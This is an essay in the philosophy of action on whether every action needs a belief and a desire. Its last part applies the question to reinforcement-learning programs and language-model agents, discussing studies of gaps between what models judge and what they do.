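A belief can prevent an action even if the action doesn't require the opposite belief. A fire alarm would stop you typing, for example, but a belief that there is no fire isn't why you type. Similarly, James would presumably have left the pin alone if someone had told him that it marked a place for the carpet fitter, but it doesn't follow that he picked it up partly because he believed that nobody needed it there.

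Searle's example of the thinker who suddenly gets up and paces about is harder to fit into the belief–desire model, because the thinker has no obvious aim. Nanay says that to save the model, we would have to suppose that the thinker very quickly forms an unconscious desire to pace, an unconscious belief about how to do it and an unconscious prior intention. The thinker would also need an unconscious pragmatic representation to avoid the furniture, and only this representation has independent support.

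This overstates what the model requires. Davidson's belief-desire pair does not include a prior intention, and anyone who has paced for years already believes that pacing begins with getting up. The model's defender therefore has to add only a desire to move about, and it is hardly ad hoc to attribute restlessness to someone stuck on a problem.

A variation on the example supports Nanay's argument better. Suppose a child is asleep in the room below and the floorboards creak. The thinker knows this and would have stayed in his chair if he had thought of it, but he remembers only after two steps. His belief was relevant but had no effect on whether he got up, which suggests that he started without drawing on what he knew. This is better evidence for premise 4 than his lack of awareness of any belief. But his restlessness may still have been a desire.

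Brian O'Shaughnessy drew attention to acts with even less point, such as idly moving your tongue around your mouth, which he called *subintentional*. In *Belief, Desire, and Action*, Colin McGinn asks what belief about means you could have while your tongue is "rolling around pointlessly". It is also hard to find a desire, since people often don't know they are moving their tongue until somebody mentions it, and they can stop without feeling they have missed anything.

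Nanay thinks that such acts, such as tapping your foot while you listen to music, may involve no representation of the world. If he is right, either premise 1 is false of these acts or they are not actions. But someone who taps in time is responding to the beat, and someone who idly runs their tongue round a chipped tooth is following its shape. These acts seem more likely to have both components, which would make them good examples for premise 4.

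Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) concerns things people do intentionally out of emotion but not to achieve anything, such as kicking a door in anger. Someone who does this may well say they just wanted to. So the desire may be present, but a belief that the kick would serve some purpose is missing.

Defenders of Hume's view reply that the angry person wants to kick the door and believes that swinging a leg is a way of kicking it. Scarantino and Nielsen (2015), in *Voodoo dolls and angry lions*, reject this reply because, they argue, such pairs of desire and belief are neither necessary nor sufficient for emotional actions. The pair does leave something out, since it fits equally well when you calmly kick a door that sticks. An angry person whose leg is in plaster may also thump the table instead, which is not a way of kicking a door. It looks as if the anger favours a range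 of violent movements, and the wish to kick is just the form it took on this occasion. A Humean could answer that the anger produced a different desire each time. I doubt this case alone can settle the matter.

### Beliefs you have all along

Nobody denies that James had beliefs about pins; Premise 4 is only that he didn't need them. Nanay recognises that he has to rule out an action's requiring a belief as well as a pragmatic representation. He replies that we shouldn't posit unconscious beliefs merely to save a theory. That is a fair reply to someone who posits a new belief to explain the action, but not to someone who appeals to a belief James already had. For such standing beliefs, we have to ask whether they played any part in the action.

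Stored knowledge sometimes affects even simple actions. Nanay mentions an experiment with two British brands of matches, Swan Vestas and Scottish Bluebell, whose boxes differ in size by 25 per cent. The experimenters enlarged a Scottish Bluebell box to the size of a Swan Vestas box. People opened their hands less for the enlarged box than for the real Swan Vestas, apparently because they knew Scottish Bluebell as the smaller brand. Nanay uses the result to argue that pragmatic representations are sensitive to what we know. His opponents could also cite it as an example of background knowledge affecting an ordinary grasp. But the result concerns *how* people picked up the box, and they could presumably have picked up a plain box without knowing anything about matches.

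Habits provide evidence against the view that action requires beliefs and desires. Suppose you moved house last month, and on the way home from work you turn left towards your old address. If a passenger had asked you just before the turn where you live, you would have given your new address. You don't want to go to the old house, and you don't believe that turning left will take you to the new one. A defender of the view could say that you briefly believe it will, but the only evidence for this belief is the turn it is supposed to explain.

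You were driving because you wanted to get home. The belief–desire model explains the journey this way, but it doesn't explain the turn. So whether the example shows an action without a desire depends on whether the turn is an action in its own right or only part of one. I think it is an action in its own right, because you could be blamed for making it without looking.

### Half an action

Another reply is that the examples are not actions. Davidson would have to say this about idly moving your tongue, because you don't do it intentionally under any description. Nicholas Bloom, in an essay for the student journal *Aporia*, argues similarly that emotional outbursts either fit Davidson's formula or are unintentional.

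Nanay thinks the line between actions and mere movements is not sharp. He calls the cases in between "semi-actions" and explains them as lacking one of Brand's components.

| Movement | Representational component | Trigger | Nanay's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting up to fetch a yoghurt | Present | Present | Action |
| Jumping up to pace about | Present | Present | Action |
| Reaching for a beach ball that you know is behind a clear screen | Present | Missing | Semi-action |
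| Jumping back from a snake behind glass | Present | Missing | Semi-action |
| Movements of an "anarchic" hand | Present | Missing | Semi-action |
| Tapping a foot to music | Missing | Present | Subintentional act |
| Knee-jerk reflex | Missing | Missing | Mere movement |

Charles Darwin put his face close to the glass in front of a puff adder at the zoo, determined not to move if it struck, but leapt back a yard or two when it did. People with anarchic hand syndrome make skilful movements with one hand that they don't intend and that may conflict with what the other hand is doing. Nanay reports that most people, when asked to classify the three semi-actions, put them somewhere between actions and non-actions.

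The explanation is neat, but there is a problem with Nanay's reason for saying that the trigger is missing. He says that something outside the person moves them to act. But the pin was also outside James, and noticing it seems to have prompted him to pick it up. By the same reasoning, James's act would be a semi-action, and Nanay would lose one of his main examples. A pedestrian who sets off when the light turns green would also be performing a semi-action, but crossing the road is surely an action.

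He also treats utilization behaviour differently. When patients with frontal damage climb into any bed they see, he says their conative component is oversensitive rather than absent. He could say the same about Darwin, and I don't see what in the two cases would justify different explanations.

If Darwin's leap were an action, it would be excellent evidence for premise 4. He knew that the glass protected him and he wanted to stay still, so his beliefs and desires counted against leaping. But Nanay calls the leap only half an action, and so gives up an example that could have helped his argument.

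### When anything that moves you counts as a desire

Someone could also define a desire as whatever moves a person to act. Premise 3 would then be false by definition, whatever experiments or examples showed. McGinn complains in *Action Explanation* that philosophers already use the word "promiscuously", and that this is why some of them resort to the term "pro attitude". Davidson's list of pro attitudes includes urges, so restlessness would count, and perhaps the urge to kick a door.

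Davidson's version still isn't trivial, because he also requires the agent to believe, perceive or notice that *the action* has some property, such as being a way to quench thirst. Seeing that a cup is within reach and narrow enough to grip doesn't meet this requirement, because it concerns the cup. So stretching the word "desire" saves only the desire half of the belief-desire pair. If we also count any state that guides a movement as a belief, the model amounts to the claim that something moved the agent and something guided the agent, which is Brand's division with different labels.

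*A Treatise of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2008) is more open to counterexamples because it requires a desire and a suitable means–end belief for every action. McGinn's example of flexing a finger is awkward for this view. You may want to flex it, but you don't believe that contracting certain forearm muscles is a good way to do so, and most people don't know which muscles these are. Flexing a finger is a basic action, in Danto's sense, so there is no means for the belief to be about. Sinhababu could reply that you believe simply that you can flex your finger at will. Adults do seem to believe this, but it isn't clear that this is a belief about means.

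### Carruthers on habits, skills and sudden fright

In *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Peter Carruthers draws on experimental psychology and neuroscience, rather than Brand's division, to attack the belief–desire model. He thinks that philosophers who rely on introspection and imagined examples have missed several large classes of action. In *Which actions?*, the first of a series of posts about the book, he lists actions that people don't perform for reasons and that don't result from decisions based on beliefs and desires.

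Some of the things we do without reasons are habits. Others are fast, skilled responses, and the chapter *Habits, Skills, and Know-How* includes many acts of speech among them. A professional tennis player may begin his return before he is conscious of where the serve is going. Afterwards he may say that he saw heavy topspin coming to his forehand and decided to play down the line. Carruthers thinks this is false if the player means that he consciously saw the ball and then decided. The player is interpreting his own stroke from what he generally wants on a tennis court. According to Carruthers, we all do this, which is why we so rarely notice how much we do without reasons.

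The last group consists of actions that emotions and other affective states cause directly. Some only express a feeling, like the face people make when something disgusts them. Others seem to have a goal, such as turning to run from a sudden threat. Carruthers denies that such running serves a goal, although an observer, or the runner a minute later, will naturally say that the runner was trying to get away.

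The tennis player seems to me the least convincing of these examples. He is on the court because he wants to win, and he has been waiting for the serve, intending to return it. His beliefs and desires explain why he hit the ball, though not why he hit it down the line. Carruthers also lists the fine movements within everyday actions, such as the exact way you shape your hand around a cup. These are even weaker evidence for premise 4, since you may have picked up the cup for a good reason.

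Sudden fright is a better example, and Darwin's leap supports Carruthers's account of it. If Darwin had jumped *in order to* escape, his knowledge that he was already safe should have kept him still. But the leap shows only that no belief about means was involved. In his chapter on *Affect-Caused Action*, Carruthers counts desires among the affective states that can cause an action directly, so a desire could cause an action of this kind without help from a belief.

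Philosophers often defend their focus on reasoned action by saying that such action is what makes humans special. Carruthers replies that the ability to learn new skills is at least as distinctive, and that hunter-gatherers spread across the world mainly by accumulating know-how and less through individual cleverness. He accepts that an action you have thought over draws on more of your values, so we can hold you especially responsible for it. But he denies that you are passive when you act from habit, skill or feeling.

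#### Two things called "desire"

Carruthers thinks the model is largely right about decisions. When you decide what to do in light of your beliefs and desires, you form an intention, which leads to action. He adds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly every decision, and he calls them the "common currency" of decision-making in his summary of *Decision-Making and Goals*. In the same chapter, he argues that the ordinary word "desire" covers two quite different states.

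In an *affective* desire, you picture an action or outcome and the picture already contains some pleasure. A goal or an intention is a "cold" state that need not involve any feeling. In *The Will*, Carruthers describes a student who has the goal of studying for a test and an affective desire to play a video game. When she remembers the test, the goal directs her attention to the textbook and suppresses competing thoughts and movements. After a sleepless night, the suppression works less well and the game is harder to resist.

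If she studies, she does what she intended but perhaps not what she most desired, since the game may still be more attractive. Distinguishing intentions from affective desires makes it easy to find actions without *affective* desires, because people routinely carry out intentions without any feeling of attraction. This gives Nanay little support, since Davidson would count the goal as a pro attitude, but a defender of the model should say which of the two states every action is supposed to need. Carruthers also rejects attempts to reduce intentions to a special kind of desire or belief, so he could not accept Audi's suggestion that the motivating part of an intention is just a want.

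Carruthers and Nanay disagree about what makes us act. According to Carruthers, an affective desire includes an automatic urge to move that leads to action unless something inhibits it. This urge has content because it is meant to change the world in a particular way, whereas Nanay's trigger may have none. Nanay also resists the idea that our perceptions would set us moving if nothing held them back. On Carruthers's view, premise 3 is false of many emotional actions if we count the urge as part of the desire.

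The argument is closer to being right about the moment of decision. In *Mental actions*, Carruthers considers an experiment in which people watch a field of moving dots and press one key if the dots move mostly to the right and another if they move mostly to the left. Activity builds up in two competing groups of neurons, and the decision is the moment one group reaches its threshold. Carruthers says that reaching the threshold is not an action, because it takes no time and the person doesn't control it. Someone could reply that the decision includes the build-up, which does take time. But if he is right about the threshold, the final trigger of a deliberate action is something that happens in you rather than something else you do. This trigger isn't a desire either, although it results from activity that represents your reasons.

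### Choosing between two jobs

Nanay challenges the belief–desire model even as an account of our most deliberate choices. Suppose you must choose between a job at a famous university in a dull town and one at a mediocre university in a wonderful city. According to the model, you compare how far each job would satisfy your desires, given your beliefs. Nanay thinks that you instead imagine yourself in each situation and choose the one you prefer.

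He points out that you use your imagination three times. You imagine what the situation will be like, including things you can't know, such as how you will spend your Saturday nights. You imagine what sort of person you will be by then, and you imagine being that person in that situation. Since all of this is unreliable, he concludes that you have little reason to expect your important decisions to turn out for the best.

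His evidence against the model is that irrelevant things influence decisions. He cites studies in which people judged others differently after holding a warm drink, or made different moral judgements at a desk with greasy stains and old pizza boxes. He argues that the drink doesn't change anyone's beliefs or desires about the person they are judging, whereas imagination is known to be easily swayed. He thinks the model can accommodate such findings only by adding one excuse after another, which the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos regarded as the mark of a degenerating research programme.

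Psychologists who repeated the warm-drink experiment with larger samples did not find the effect. The results about how a choice is presented are much more reliable, but the model can explain at least some of them. Nanay mentions that people choose differently between a certain sum and an even chance of double that sum, depending on whether they stand to gain or lose the money. Suppose that the value you put on a gain is the square root of its size, and the value you put on a loss is minus the square root of its size. A certain gain of £50 is then worth 7.1 to you and an even chance of gaining £100 is worth 5, so you take the certain sum. For losses, the figures are −7.1 and −5, so you gamble. Your beliefs about the odds are the same both times, but your choices differ because you care about gains and losses, and not only about how much money you end up with.

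Prospect theory, the account of risky choice developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, explains the pattern in roughly this way. Nanay himself counts the theory as a version of the belief–desire model.

The case for imagination is stronger in another of his examples. People want a bigger prize to enter a 100-ticket lottery if they know that one person, Jennifer, holds the other 99 tickets. Their chance of winning is 1 in 100 either way, but they can easily picture Jennifer with the winning ticket. But the obvious explanation is that picturing her win makes it seem more likely, in which case imagination affects the decision through something very like a belief.

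Nanay's account also leaves a place for desire. After imagining both jobs, you choose the one that "you prefer", and a preference is a pro attitude. Carruthers explains how this preference arises. On his view, when you imagine an outcome, your brain responds with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of the imagined outcome and makes you desire it or not. This keeps Nanay's plausible idea that we often decide by imagining, but treats imagining as one way desires arise. I find it more convincing than replacing desires with imagination.

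### Acting with a purpose and acting for a reason

Stephen Butterfill argued for a different division in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001). Suppose you see that the last bus is about to leave, and you run. You may have no view about whether you are running to reach the bus before it leaves or to make the driver see you and wait, and feel only dismay at the thought of missing it. Butterfill calls such actions "information-based but unreflective", and contrasts them with actions done for reasons, in which your awareness of a consideration *as* a reason helps cause what you do.

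Butterfill proposes that two theories philosophers usually treat as rivals are each correct about one of the two kinds of action. Suppose Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. She likes lilies, and she also appreciates being given flowers of any kind, so either fact could justify the purchase. A Mentalist, such as Davidson, thinks that something in Ashwin's mind determines which fact was his reason. A Teleologist, such as Millikan, thinks that the function of the action determines it. If buying lilies has cheered people up in the past because they liked lilies, then Sarah's liking them is Ashwin's reason.

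He cites Dickinson and Balleine's experiments on rats with an aversion to sugar as evidence that animals can act purposively without thinking about reasons. He thinks associations alone can't explain the results. He describes a version in which the lever still delivers sugar, but the versions with a disconnected lever support his conclusion better.

Against the Teleologist he offers Tom, who overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger, Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. The Teleologist can't explain why this is irrational, because on her view Tom's reasons have to favour what he does. Tom is also a problem for Davidson, because Tom wants to impress Ayesha but doesn't believe that overtaking will do it. A Mentalist can say why Tom is irrational by his own lights, but that doesn't yet explain why he overtook. Perhaps excitement caused him to overtake directly, as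 Carruthers would suggest, but then it is doubtful that Tom did it *in order to* impress anyone.

Butterfill's distinction gives Nanay less help than we might expect. The person running for the bus wants to catch it and has noticed that it is leaving, and Butterfill accepts that unreflective actions depend on beliefs, or at least on states that carry information. The runner simply isn't concerned with how the running is justified. Many examples that seem to lack beliefs and desires may lack only this concern. James, for instance, hadn't thought about why he was picking up the pin, but he could have told us if anyone had asked.

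### An appeal to the will

McGinn's *Action Explanation* goes further than Nanay or Carruthers, claiming that beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient for action. It lists sleepwalking, humming, pulling your ear lobe and shifting in bed while asleep as actions to which the belief-desire model doesn't apply. McGinn thinks all actions are alike in that the agent wills them. On this view, the will is a "mysterious trigger" that almost anything can set off, including a moral judgement, a pang of hunger or a vivid mental image, and nobody knows how it works.

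He is more cautious in his other essay, where he holds that flexing a finger requires a desire but no belief about means, and that some actions come from a belief alone. For example, someone brought up to think that medicine is their calling might apply to medical school because they *believe* they want to be a doctor, when they really want to sing opera. On this view every action involves a belief, a desire or both, which would make Nanay's conclusion false.

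The appeal to the will has the same weakness as Brand's "self-pushing", because it names what moves us but doesn't help us recognise it. Saying that you willed the reach for the tea doesn't explain why you reached then, and it is odd to say that a sleeper wills a change of position. When a reader asked McGinn why anyone would will jumping off a bridge rather than pottering in the garden, he suggested that the person might have wanted to know what it felt like, or wanted a bath. These are desires, which we usually cite to explain why a person did one thing and not another.

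### The version that survives

The case against beliefs is stronger than the case against desires. When you turn towards your old house or flex a finger, it is hard to find a belief about means that the action might need. You even have a belief that should prevent the turn. Calling the pragmatic representation a belief would not restore the traditional explanation, because knowing where the steering wheel is doesn't give you a reason to turn it. So we can be fairly confident that some actions don't require a belief–desire *pair*.

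Nanay's best examples of actions that require no desire either are habitual slips and idle movements like the tongue's, where no outcome seems to attract the agent and nothing about the action suggests one. He can't rely on anger or restlessness, which may well involve a desire, or on a trigger without content, since a desire might still be needed to motivate the action. I think the slips and idle movements probably are actions without desires. But a critic would not be obviously wrong to insist that the tongue's movement isn't an action, and that the wrong turn is only part of a drive home.

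The argument does not show that *most* actions are of this sort, and Nanay's case against beliefs and desires in decision-making fails. The version of the argument that survives is compatible with Davidson's 1963 claim, which was about what it is to do something for a reason. It conflicts with his later view that every action is intentional under some description, because someone who runs their tongue round a chipped tooth does not do so intentionally until they notice that they are doing it.

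## What the distinction implies for AI agents

Someone who idly moves their tongue around their mouth isn't trying to bring anything about, so the example can't show whether acting *towards an end* requires a desire. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a bee that might act towards an end without one. Sensing nectar directly triggers the bee's flight, which usually takes it to the nectar even though it has no desire to get there.

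Bach, Brand and Nanay developed their views for people and animals, but some software seems to work in much the same way. Applying the distinction between representation and trigger to software extends their views. We can ask what makes an AI system's action possible, what starts it, and whether any of the system's states represents the outcome as something to bring about.

### Ascribing goals and finding them

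One approach answers the last question by looking at behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition of desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if your beliefs were true. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions *as if* it had beliefs and goals. Both are close to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating something as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we accept Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of calling a system an agent is good evidence that it is one.

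On Stalnaker's definition, the bee desires nectar after all, but this tells us nothing about how the bee works.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming that it is optimising for that goal. A mouse heading for some cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. They are right to warn of this ambiguity, but it doesn't show that objective measurement is impossible. We could test between these goals by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but that is true of people's desires too.

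A second approach requires real internal representations of goals. Nicholas Shea places under it the "robust agency" described in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long et al., 2024). Long and colleagues divide robust agency into intentional, reflective and rational levels. They think an intentional agent may have welfare, since your life plausibly goes better when your desires are satisfied. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, Jeff Sebo also recognises a *minimal* agency, which involves goal-directed behaviour and adaptation to an environment. Beliefs, desires and intentions come in only at the next level, so O'Brien's bee could be a minimal agent.

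Patrick Butlin, who argued that hunger is not a desire, made a similar distinction in a 2023 article on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. He argued that such systems can meet the conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment may even act for reasons. Clémence Bergerot was more cautious at the symposium that Facal reports. She granted that these systems are goal-directed in a rudimentary way, but pointed out that their designers specify the goals.

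*Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (Shea, 2025) calls a system *outcome-directed* if the description rests on its behaviour alone, and *goal-directed* if it has internal representations of the relevant kind. Shea also thinks that an agent's goals need some coherence. At a buffet, for example, you may want both to eat a great deal and to keep your friends' good opinion. If you kept switching between these goals, you might achieve neither. Accounts based on behaviour include this requirement automatically, because they ascribe goals only where behaviour forms a coherent pattern. Accounts based on internal representations have to add it, since a system could represent ten goals and keep undoing its own work.

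Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, which seems right given how often people's actions work against each other. But coherence is more plausible as a condition on being an agent than on having a desire. If you want to stay up late and also want to be rested tomorrow, those desires conflict, but you still have both.

### Two programs that turn left

Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that the same left turn at a junction can come from comparing two paths, from a stored response or from a simple local rule. Suppose two programs have each learned a small maze where turning left leads to tea, which earns a reward of 0.8, and turning right leads to a biscuit, which earns 0.3.

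The first program is a learned policy with no model of outcomes. It stores one number for each turn, 0.8 for left and 0.3 for right, and takes the turn with the larger number. The second is a planner. It stores where each turn leads, left to tea and right to biscuits, and separately stores what tea and biscuits are worth. Both programs turn left at first. If we tell them that tea is worth nothing, the planner turns right at once. The policy has no stored value for tea to update, so it keeps turning left until enough unrewarded turns have lowered the number for left below the number for right, much as a rat keeps pressing a lever out of habit after the food has lost its value.

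The policy's number has content by the test used for hunger and intentions, because it can be too high, and this explains why the program lowers it when a left turn brings less reward than predicted. But the number represents how much reward follows a left turn, and it would be the same if the reward came from soup instead of tea. Nothing in the policy represents tea as something to bring about, although the program reliably gets tea.

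O'Brien would deny that the policy is an intentional agent, because she thinks such agents need to be flexible. A bee without desires might keep flying at a barrier, whereas a desire for nectar could lose its force once the bee registered that the nectar was out of reach. But a policy could also become flexible by meeting many barriers in training and learning to go round them, without representing what lies on the other side.

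The planner more plausibly has a desire. *Can AI systems have free will?* defines desires as representations of a target state or as rankings of possible states, and the planner's values rank tea above biscuits. These values also combine with what could loosely be called its beliefs about where each turn leads.

A program that uses a *successor representation* falls between these two. It stores predictions of where each action tends to lead, so it would respond at once if tea lost its value, without simulating either path. But if somebody moved the tea to the right-hand branch, it would keep turning left until it had relearned its predictions. So a system can pass a devaluation test without thinking ahead when it chooses.

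In both the policy and the planner, a clock triggers the action, because the maze software calls the program at every step and the program must return a move. The clock does not represent tea, and the planner's high value for tea would never produce a move if the calls stopped. If "wait" is an available move, though, the stored values help determine when the program stops waiting.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that agents have to different degrees. They treat selecting and initiating a behaviour as one capacity, but one of their examples suggests that the two can be separate. A robot vacuum cleaner starts up periodically to check for dust, then turns itself on or off as the dust level varies. A timer with no representational content starts the check, while a reading of the dust level, which can be wrong, starts the cleaning.

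### A language model in a loop

A language model turns text into more text. Developers make it an agent by putting it inside an ordinary program. The program sends the model a prompt that describes a task and the available tools. It then reads the model's output, runs whatever tool the output calls for, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This continues until the output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. A user's message can start the process, or a scheduler can start it every morning while the user is asleep.

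| | Learned policy | Planner | Language model in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes the action possible | Registering the junction, and a stored number for each turn | A model of where each turn leads | The text so far, and what the network computes from it |
| What starts it | A clock | A clock | A user or scheduler starts the run; the program calls the model and carries out its output |
| What represents the outcome as something to bring about | Nothing | The values it attaches to outcomes | The prompt; whether any internal state does is an open question |

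Brand held that the cognitive and conative components belong to a single mental event. In a language agent, the corresponding parts may run on different computers. *Decomposing Agency* argues that goals and the capacity to act need not sit in the same component, even though they do in people. If so, perhaps we should be asking about the whole loop rather than the model.

The surrounding program sometimes does more than start the action. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a program searched the model's output for the word "ACTION" followed by a choice. If the program found no valid choice, it chose one at random. In those cases the program supplied both the timing and the choice, so it would be odd to call the result the model's action.

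The model also has some influence over timing, because it can write out reasoning before it answers and its own output ends the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. The researchers cut its reasoning off at many points and made it choose one of four moves immediately. Across 1,276 decisions, the move it favoured typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the model stated a decision in its reasoning, it typically did so 523 tokens (words or parts of words) after that point.

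Interrupting the model resembles the experiments in which a loud noise released a movement people had already prepared. The interruption brings out whichever move is ready, but carries no information about which way to go. The comparison is weaker for early interruptions, because the favoured move changed six times on average before it settled. An early interruption therefore often brings out a choice the model would have dropped.

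Okcu and colleagues also asked the model questions about the grid, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In the decisions they tested this way, the favoured move changed 682 times, and an answer also changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. So a new belief about the grid, at least one these questions could detect, rarely explains why the model switched.

Changing the written reasoning had much larger effects. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second most probable move was correct, the model nearly always switched to it, unless it already gave its top move a probability of at least 95 per cent, in which case it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. Pushing the model's internal activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random push did. The text the model has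 just written therefore seems to be a large part of what guides its next move. As Okcu and colleagues note, they tried only some of the possible edits to the internal activity, so the failed edits don't show that this activity has no effect.

### Stating one choice and making another

Schmied and colleagues report the best-known evidence that language models write out the right choice and then make a different one. They gave Gemma2 27B, a Google model released in 2024, a row of buttons with unknown average payouts and told it to use a standard algorithm for choosing between them. The algorithm scores each button by its payout so far plus a bonus for being unfamiliar, and gives untried buttons top priority. The model had to calculate the scores and then press the highest-scoring button, 50 times in each of 64 games.

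The agent identified the right button 87 per cent of the time, though the paper's introduction puts this figure at 64 per cent. Even when it identified the right button, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

Another result suggests that the model's main failing, which looks like weakness of will, was that it seldom tried new buttons. When the setup ensured that it had tried every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm, so it could choose sensibly among familiar buttons. The smallest model in the study, Gemma2 2B, had a different problem that looks more like habit. After a history in which one button appeared repeatedly, it chose that button up to 96 per cent of the time, regardless of its reward. It is hard to see what desire would explain this, or a driver's turn towards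 an old address.

Some of the later evidence is weaker than it first appears. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three buttons on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model identified the right button only 13.7 per cent of the time, and pressed it in 41.6 per cent of those cases. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the model may not have been doing the calculation at all, and it had little knowledge to act on.

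*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a gap of 53 percentage points in a model that read medical cases. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 98.2 per cent at telling hazardous cases from harmless ones, but the model's answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, not the share of hazards it catches, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure the gap. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples, and the model had not. There may well be a gap, but its size is unclear.

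*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) looked for two signals in Llama-3.1-70B, one for whether the model needs a tool and one for whether it calls the tool. At the last step before the output, the directions of these signals were nearly perpendicular (cosines of −0.018 and 0.026). This shows that they aren't aligned at that step, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly perpendicular. The model might still have used information about need at an earlier stage.

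Written reasoning seems to close much of the gap between judgement and action. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested models on tasks that always required a tool, and measured how much more often they judged correctly but acted wrongly than the reverse. The difference was 42.58 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-235B that answers directly, and 1.96 for the version that reasons first, so the failure is not a fixed feature of language models. Okcu and colleagues found three cases in which a reasoning model reported that a wall blocked its way and moved towards it anyway, but they present these only as illustrations. The model also gave its reports separately from its decisions, so whatever produced the report may have played no part in the move.

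Okcu and colleagues tried to measure the gap between a model's beliefs and its actions without relying on the model's own reports. They used classifiers to estimate from its internal activity where it "believes" it is, for example a probability of 0.8 for square A and 0.2 for square B. They inferred how much it values each square from its past moves. Given that belief and those values, the *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the model makes.

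| Move | Value if on A | Value if on B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 |
| Left | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

If the model moves left, the gap is 0.5. In the experiment, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the classifiers became worse at locating the model on the grid. But the result rests on a rough estimate of what the model values. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When we know this little about a system's preferences, we can't be confident that it acted against them.

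*STOCKTAKE* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison. A model manages an inventory for 26 weeks and has to infer six hidden conditions from noisy weekly signs. The paper compares the model with a reference strategy that can't see those conditions either, to distinguish losses caused by misjudging the situation from losses caused by acting badly on a correct judgement.

### Searching for a goal inside the model

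Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that somebody has given it:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with some error each time. Suppose random choices give an average height of 15.0 centimetres, the model could reach 16.2 if it measured as well as it does when measuring is its only task, and it actually reaches 15.9. Its score is 0.9 ÷ 1.2, or 0.75.

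Most of the eight models fell short of a full score, often because they took fewer measurements than they did when measuring was the whole task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up measurements. The score usefully separates effort from ability. But a model could stop measuring early because its training favoured short answers, so we can't tell from a low score whether the model lacks a desire, has a weak one or has a competing one.

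Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goals inside gpt-oss-20b as it moved around grids of various sizes. They trained classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The maps were imprecise, but they usually placed the goal within about two squares of its true position. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were the best ones according to its map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were correct according to the map, which suggests that many of them came from misrepresenting where things were rather than from lacking a goal.

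Representing where the goal square is doesn't amount to having the goal of reaching it. The model's map also includes walls, which it doesn't have the goal of reaching. A state that locates the goal square is more like one of Nanay's pragmatic representations, which don't motivate action.

The classifiers also predicted the model's next five moves from its internal activity before it began reasoning. They got all five right 7.3 per cent of the time, against about 0.1 per cent for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but a system can have a sequence of moves ready without representing what they are for. Altering the internal activity changed the model's choices only when Arghal and colleagues altered every layer at once, and they say they have not established a causal link.

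Their most suggestive result concerns a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. We could say it had a second desire, for keys, which would count against its coherence in Shea's sense. Or the key may have triggered the moves without the model representing any outcome, as objects trigger actions in patients with utilization behaviour. To test between these explanations, researchers could tell the model that picking up the key ends the game in failure. If it still moved towards the key, a desire for what the key brings would be a poor explanation.

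Failing to find a representation is also hard to interpret. Sion tested whether a language model's activity before a choice contains information about where the path it did not choose would have led. In pairs of matched worlds, a classifier was correct 52.1 per cent of the time, not reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Sion concludes only that this method did not detect the information in these tasks, and another method might find it.

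Finding no desire-like state in a system therefore doesn't show that its behaviour is undirected. Researchers may have missed the state, or the system may be like the policy in the maze, which reliably gets tea without one. Because the policy can do this, a system that keeps reaching some outcome doesn't necessarily represent that outcome as something to bring about.

### Caring about the outcome

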